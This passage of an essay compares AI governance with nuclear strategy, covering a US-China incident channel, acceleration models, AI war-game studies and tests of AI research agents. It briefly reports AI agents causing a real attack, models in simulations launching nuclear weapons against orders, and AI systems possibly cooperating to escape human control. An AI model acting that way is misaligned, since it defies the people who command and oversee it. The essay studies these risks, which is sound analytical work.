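The main step between the United States and China is a channel for reporting AI incidents. Fujimoto and Benz recount that Michael Horowitz and colleagues proposed confidence-building measures for military AI in 2020. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The United States announced the incident channel and regular talks on 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September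 2026) uses the American name for the talks, but Beijing called them the China-U.S. AI Dialogue in its statement the next day. The next exchange is due by November.

The two governments acted before a crisis, which is an improvement on the hotline, set up only after the Cuban missile crisis. But governments can use a channel to share only what they know. OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the July attack to work out that its own agents were probably responsible. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Washington would have had nothing reliable to tell Beijing for more than a week. When Maultsby's U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace in 1962, a delay of 100 minutes was already too long.

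The table gives the three dates for five ideas about AI. The first two columns are approximate.

| Idea | First statement | Worked-out analysis | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate dangerous systems | By 2014 | Partial | Company practice; failed in July 2026 |
| Slow a race between states | By 2014 | Simple models, 2016–26 | No agreement |
| Deter a bid for dominance by sabotage | 2023–25 | Begun in 2025; disputed | No declared policy |
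| Test models for dangerous abilities | By 2023 | METR's tasks outgrown by May 2026 | Company practice since 2023; outside auditors promised in 2026 |
| Share information between rivals | By 2020 | Little on incidents involving private companies | Channel announced in September 2026 |

### Better prepared than in 1945, or worse?

People who think the AI field is ahead of its nuclear predecessor can point to how many more people work on it. In the late 1940s, perhaps a dozen civilians worked seriously on nuclear strategy. Whole institutes now study AI risk, and Hatz found 43 works on just the comparison between AI and nuclear technology. AI researchers also inherited concepts from nuclear strategy, so they don't have to work out from scratch what crisis stability is or that two rivals can share an interest.

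AI researchers can also test at least some of their worries by experiment, whereas Philip Green complained that nobody could test deterrence. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five language models in charge of imaginary countries and found that all of them tended to escalate, occasionally as far as using nuclear weapons. Xu and colleagues found in 2025 that newer models in simulations sometimes launched such weapons against orders. Models may behave differently in a real government, but armed forces can learn from these results before they rely on the models, while nuclear strategists had to wait decades for historical studies of deterrence.

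Bad news about AI also reaches the public sooner. Parker Jones's memorandum on the Goldsboro bombs stayed secret for more than 40 years. The public had three reports on the Hugging Face attack within seven weeks, from OpenAI, METR and the safety group Redwood.

The pessimists' best evidence concerns the technology itself. Physicists in 1945 understood the bomb well enough to calculate what a larger one would destroy, whereas AI developers discover their models' abilities after building them. AI systems might also cooperate to escape human control, a risk that bombs never posed. After Hiroshima, nobody could reasonably dispute that the bomb existed, but experts still disagree about whether AGI is near and what it would do. Officials can therefore find credible advisers who support very different timelines. Brundage forecast in 2025 that AI would be able to do most valuable computer-based work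 by 2027, while Mueller, in the same collection, did not expect AGI before the 2030s.

Inherited ideas may prove a handicap. A new field that begins with deterrence may overlook accidents inside companies, just as early cyber strategists may have spent too long on retaliation. The July attack was neither a government's decision nor a bid for dominance, and the theories that strategists had developed most fully did little to explain it.

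The auditors promised under the White House accord also have less time than RAND, which could be two or three years late and still change how the Air Force used its bases. The auditors will have to judge models that can already do more than METR's tasks can measure, and those models will have changed again before anyone finishes a better test.

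## Could AI supply the missing analysis in time?

Hydrogen bombs could not help anyone analyze nuclear strategy, so Brodie, Wohlstetter and Schelling had to do the work themselves, with a few colleagues and, at RAND, some early computers. AI could help, because a model able to do a strategist's work would add to the supply of analysis, though it would also cut the time available. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it means that relying on the nuclear precedent could lead us to either overestimate or underestimate the risk that understanding of AI will come too late.

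### A century in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, imagine that every discovery, invention and political upheaval from 1925 to 2025 had happened in the first ten years. About 200 days would have passed between the discovery of fission and the first atomic bomb test (dividing the real interval by ten gives closer to 240). The Manhattan Project would have started in October 1926, and the bomb would have fallen on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum, and Arkhipov would have had less than an hour to calm his captain.

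MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably cause an acceleration of about this size. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that each year companies can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability, because running them gets ten times cheaper and the stock of chips grows two and a half times. If people and AI each contributed one unit of research this year, next year people would contribute 1.04 units and AI 25, making the total 13 times as large. The estimate depends on trends that could stop, and more thinking does not always produce more technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less.

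If everything sped up by the same factor, events would take the same course in less time. But people can't think, talk or learn ten times faster, and elections and budgets keep to their calendars. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version, in which technology changes as it did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. They quote Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the Cuban negotiations and wrote that the Americans would have taken a different and much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

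### Faster thinking and slower governments

The world waited 18 years from Hiroshima to the hotline. At ten times the speed, that becomes 1.8 years, or about 22 months. The shorter figure assumes that analysis and adoption both speed up tenfold, and there is no reason why they should. If it takes T years for somebody to propose a safeguard and D more years for governments to adopt it, and if these stages speed up by factors of a and b, the whole wait is

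T/a + D/b.

People had proposed a hotline by 1960, so T was about 15 years and D about 3. Iklé proposed locks on American nuclear weapons in 1958, 13 years after Hiroshima, but the Navy didn't finish fitting them until 1996 or 1997, some 38 years later.

| Speed of analysis | Speed of adoption | Wait for the hotline | Wait for the last locks |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in history | As in history | 18 years | 51 years |
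| Ten times faster | As in history | 4.5 years | 39.3 years |
| As in history | Ten times faster | 15.3 years | 16.8 years |
| Ten times faster | Ten times faster | 1.8 years | 5.1 years |

Faster analysis helps the hotline most and faster adoption helps the locks most, simply because those were the longer stages. But weapons would also be changing ten times as fast. A hotline that arrived after 4.5 years would arrive after 45 years' worth of new weapons, as if Washington and Moscow had waited until 1990. To do no worse than the real world did, the two stages must satisfy

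T/a + D/b ≤ (T + D)/10.

Even if AI made analysis instant, governments would still have to adopt the hotline 1.7 times as fast as they did, and the locks 7.5 times as fast, to have them in time. If adoption were slower than that, no amount of extra analysis would be enough.

The hotline figures also overstate how much time faster analysis could save. Hardly anyone was thinking about the idea for most of those 15 years, and AI can only shorten the time that somebody spends on a problem. The locks are probably the better comparison for AI. Turing and Good described the danger decades before the systems existed, so much of the first stage has already passed, and most of the remaining delay is likely to come from working out the details and getting governments and companies to act.

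People inside the American security establishment say much the same. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior officials and experts for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper. Many thought the decisive factor was whether armed forces could absorb AI into the way they work. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, compared the technology to a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. OpenAI sells AI to governments and gains from faster adoption, but Danzig's point doesn't depend on OpenAI's interest.

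Pruet and colleagues also show how faster research in one field could threaten second-strike capability. If AI made research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030, then by 2040 the science would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. That is about fifty years after the last of the navy's new Columbia-class submarines is due to retire, yet in 2040 that submarine might not have gone on its first patrol. An analyst with a good model could spot the danger in an afternoon, but the navy would need far longer to replace twelve submarines.

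### What can be left to later AI?

Some problems are best left until AI is better. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon do this much faster, most of the work done now will make little difference, because AI will later discover far more. They also include nanotechnology, since it will probably arrive late enough for more capable AI to help with it.

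Other problems arrive too early for AI to help. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country, and a wiser model developed later would not restore the balance, because the group would control that model too. AI may also become good at misleading the public before anyone can use it to govern such misuse.

A third group of problems is not urgent in itself, but the chance to solve them will pass. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and company heads stay in office for years. The rules that governments set now for autonomous weapons could shape the drone armies they build later. Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China might each promise to share power if it won the race to superintelligence, because a government would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power to a 20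 per cent chance of all of it.

A small model (with an invented scale of values) shows how that chance disappears. Suppose a government values a share s of power at √s, so that the first part matters to it much more than the last. If its chance of winning everything is p, it will accept any guaranteed share above p². Its rival will accept any share above (1 − p)². The part left over, which makes a deal attractive to both, is

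1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p).

When the race is even, half of all the power is available for bargaining. That share falls to about a third when one side has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and to 2 per cent when the chance is 99 per cent. Bohr made a similar case for telling Stalin about the bomb early, though by 1944 there was little doubt that the Americans would have it first. Such a deal also has to bind the winner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only that this is possible in principle.

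Even very good AI can't supply the analysis in time if it arrives after the chance to act has passed. Whether AI can help with early problems therefore depends on what it can do now.

### AI models in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had AI models play against each other as the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's move. Each then chose a public signal and an action without seeing the other's choices. The action did not have to match the signal, and came from a ladder of 30 options that ran from complete surrender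 to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent escalated to the threat of strategic strikes. When one side took a nuclear step, the other became less aggressive on its next move only a quarter of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions.

GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had deadlines. It was cautious without a deadline and lost every game against the other models, but with one it won six games out of eight, and its typical highest point on the escalation ladder rose from nuclear posturing to strategic threats. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have thought it a restrained adviser. This matters because real crises have deadlines, and a compressed decade would have more of them.

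The models predicted their opponents' moves fairly well but missed some of the most important ones. Payne's ladder gave each action a number, with tactical nuclear use starting at 450 and all-out war at 1,000, though the models saw only the descriptions of the actions. In open-ended games, Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average. But GPT-5.2 twice launched a devastating strike just after Gemini had cited its habit of backing down. One of those times, Gemini had noted that the habit might be hiding a real attack, but it still predicted only a threat.

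These results are less alarming than the headlines made them seem, partly because the game's rules rewarded escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that got far enough ahead won outright. So a player that kept conceding was bound to lose, and one that used nuclear weapons could win. Escalation under these rules is weak evidence of what a model would advise a president who would have to live with the consequences.

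Payne also built in accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the program would replace it with one up to three steps higher. Such accidents caused two of the three cases in which a model reached all-out nuclear war. The program produced these accidents, but Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, reported that unintended escalation occurred in 86 per cent of the games and took this to mean that the models had gone beyond their own reasoning. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions whose aftermath he could observe, or about 13 a game. At that rate, the rule alone would produce at least one accident in 49 to 88 per cent of games. If a simple feature of the design can be lost when a paper is reported in the news, it could also be lost when an analyst briefs a minister.

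Other games have produced different results. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear powers with a border dispute and let them set their own aims. The players avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, had blamed escalation on the texts that models learn from, which contain far more about coercion and deterrence than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson suspect the instructions instead, but they ran each version only a few times and say they can't tell which explanation is right. Their players also wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu.

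*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, reports that nuclear use in AI simulations tended to stay limited and that most games ended in stalemates, pauses or bargaining. But every one of Payne's games had a winner. Such a basic disagreement about how these crises end suggests that researchers are still learning more about their games than about nuclear war.

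Payne suggests that the taboo on nuclear use may be weaker than it looks, because few crises have tested it. That is fair, but the historical record still allows a rough check. Tertrais reviewed 25 alleged crises since 1948, and none led to nuclear use. If the crises were independent, that record is compatible with a chance of up to about 11 per cent that a crisis leads to a nuclear strike, far below 95 per cent. Payne's scenarios were harsher than most real crises, since he always made one side the aggressor. But he also cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, who gave the same American-Chinese crisis to models and to national security experts and found the models significantly more aggressive. This is some reason to think that models play these games differently from the people they stand in for.

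The simulations can still be useful. The official war games that RAND criticised in 1956 also had their main result built into the rules, but with AI players a researcher can change one rule at a time and run the game hundreds of times, which human players would never put up with. League and Dawson want a programme of this kind. It would show strategists which conclusions depend on which rules, something they have rarely known.

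### AI as a researcher

Playing out crises was a small part of what strategists did. Most of RAND's work was research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether AI can do open-ended research with little help. The team took the main research question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. They gave each question to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and time on specialised chips. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

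The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired faults in rented computers. Their first ideas were sensible, much like the authors' own. But the authors scored the agents' two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

Most of the problems were errors of judgment. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other had to design a way to detect when data no longer resembled a model's training data. It considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, and then argued that no method of that kind would work. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again, although both had more than half their budget left.

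Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that AI had done the work, and they had answered the same questions themselves in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. However, they repeated one test with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw nearly all the same failures. Stronger models have come out since, so the result describes mid-2026. Experts are also not very good at predicting such changes. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors they could not fix, which was too pessimistic. The typical estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

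RAND's own history shows why the missing skill matters. Paxson's 1950 bomber study went wrong because its question left out Soviet attacks on American airfields, not because of its calculations. Agents like those of 2026 would have finished the calculations far sooner, but nothing in the test suggests that they would have noticed the flaw in the question.

### Why mathematics is easier

AI has advanced fastest where somebody can check the answer. Pruet and colleagues observe that progress has favoured problems with a clear right and wrong, such as those in mathematics and science. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and models have since moved on to research problems. A mathematician can check a proof without knowing how anyone found it, and a computer program can check every step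 of a proof written in a suitable formal language. The same pattern appears within AI research. Kirgis and colleagues list experiments in which agents beat skilled people at automatically scored tasks, such as training a small language model faster.

A checker turns a large number of poor attempts into a good result. Suppose that one attempt in 100 is right. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one success is

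1 − 0.99^500 = 99.3%,

and a perfect checker will find it. Now suppose that the checker accepts 90 per cent of right answers but also 10 per cent of wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) = 8%.

More attempts do not improve that share and only give someone a longer list of plausible mistakes to read. If the checker accepted 1 per cent of failed attempts instead of 10 per cent, the share would rise to 48 per cent, so improving the checker helps more than making more attempts.

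The AI reviewers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues may be the start of such a checker, since they pointed out many of the faults the authors found. But both papers they reviewed were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well.

Another team can check some parts of strategy, such as how many bombers would survive an attack or whether a locking code is secure, and AI could already speed up this work a great deal. No one can check in the same way whether an enemy would order the attack, as Philip Green complained in 1966. MacAskill and Moorhouse hope that people will come to trust models that correctly forecast events with visible outcomes, and that this trust will carry over to harder questions. It may carry over to questions about elections or trade disputes. But ruling out a 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war would take about 300 years without one, so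 a model would have no track record in estimating that risk.

### Build the tools now, or wait?

The argument for waiting is that better models will make today's tools obsolete. A team that spends two years writing elaborate software to correct a model's weaknesses may find that the next model doesn't have them. Some evidence supports this. Kirgis and colleagues asked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to improve the instructions and software around their agents, using records of earlier failures. The model made sweeping changes based on single examples and did not fix the main problems. Letting the model reason for longer, however, clearly improved the papers.

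The argument for starting early is about everything else that a tool needs. Analysts have to collect data and choose test questions, officials have to clear the system for secret material, and the people who will rely on it have to learn when it is wrong. Let M be the number of months until models are good enough and L the number of months that this preparation takes. An organisation that starts now has a working tool after M or L months, whichever is longer. One that waits for good models has it after M + L months. Starting now therefore gains

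min(M, L) months.

If good models are a year away and preparation takes two years, starting now instead of waiting for the models saves a year. At ten times the usual pace of change, that year would bring a decade's worth of new technology. If good models are five years away, starting now saves two years, but the organisation could start three years from now and save just as much. Nobody knows when good models will arrive, so the choice depends on what preparation costs. RAND used the same reasoning when it asked for early funding in 1956.

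The two arguments mostly concern different things. Test questions, good data and trained officials stay useful when the model changes, but software that makes up for one model's weaknesses usually doesn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that officials in Washington and London who worked on sensitive subjects could not easily use the best publicly available models. Removing that obstacle takes time and doesn't depend on which model comes next.

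An early start also carries the risk that officials may trust a tool before it deserves trust. The danger is greatest in a crisis. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar at Princeton quoted by Jacobs, expects planners to rely more on AI when they have very little time, which is also when they can't check its advice. *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) warns that AI could overwhelm leaders with information and magnify their blind spots. In 1979, NORAD's officers needed a quick look at the radars and satellites more than further analysis. RAND's bomber study helped because the Air Force had it in peacetime, with months to argue over it. The safer course is to build tools for that slower work first, and to test any AI meant to advise in a crisis under tight deadlines long before one occurs.

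### The same tools in other hands

An analysis of how to protect a force also shows how to destroy it. RAND's 1954 report for the Air Force identified which bases a Soviet planner should hit and how many bombs it would take, so it was secret. An AI model that could produce such a report in a day could do so for either side, or for a group with no interest in stability. MacAskill and Moorhouse call one version of this danger "super-strategy". People seeking power could use AI to play their opponents off against each other, exploit loopholes and find blackmail material, with better advice than any team of human strategists could give.

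Defenders also have to repair the weaknesses they find, which is a problem of adoption rather than analysis. Suppose AI helps both sides find ten new weaknesses a month, and engineers can repair six. After a year, 48 remain open, and an attacker may need only one. A model that found twenty a month would leave the defender no better off, because engineers could still repair only six.

This objection is serious for some tools but weak for others. Soviet access to Schelling's work on surprise attack did little harm, because if Moscow protected its missiles better, both sides had less reason to strike first. An AI tool for verifying a treaty or explaining an accident to a rival would also do little harm if the rival had it. MacAskill and Moorhouse also imagine AI negotiators that could look at both governments' secrets, report only the agreement they reached and forget the rest. Each government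 would have to believe that the other had not tampered with the negotiators, which nobody can yet guarantee.

Refusing to build the dangerous tools would not keep them from rivals for long, because most of their power comes from general models that companies are developing anyway. Developers can train a model to refuse to help with a coup or a first strike, but anyone who trains their own model can leave those refusals out. Governments could keep the analysis of particular weaknesses secret and publish the methods that make both sides safer. This would repeat a compromise of the 1950s, when RAND's bomber reports stayed classified while Wohlstetter and Schelling published the general argument. It would also have the same drawback, because outsiders would lack the numbers they need to check insiders' claims, as Brodie did in 1946.
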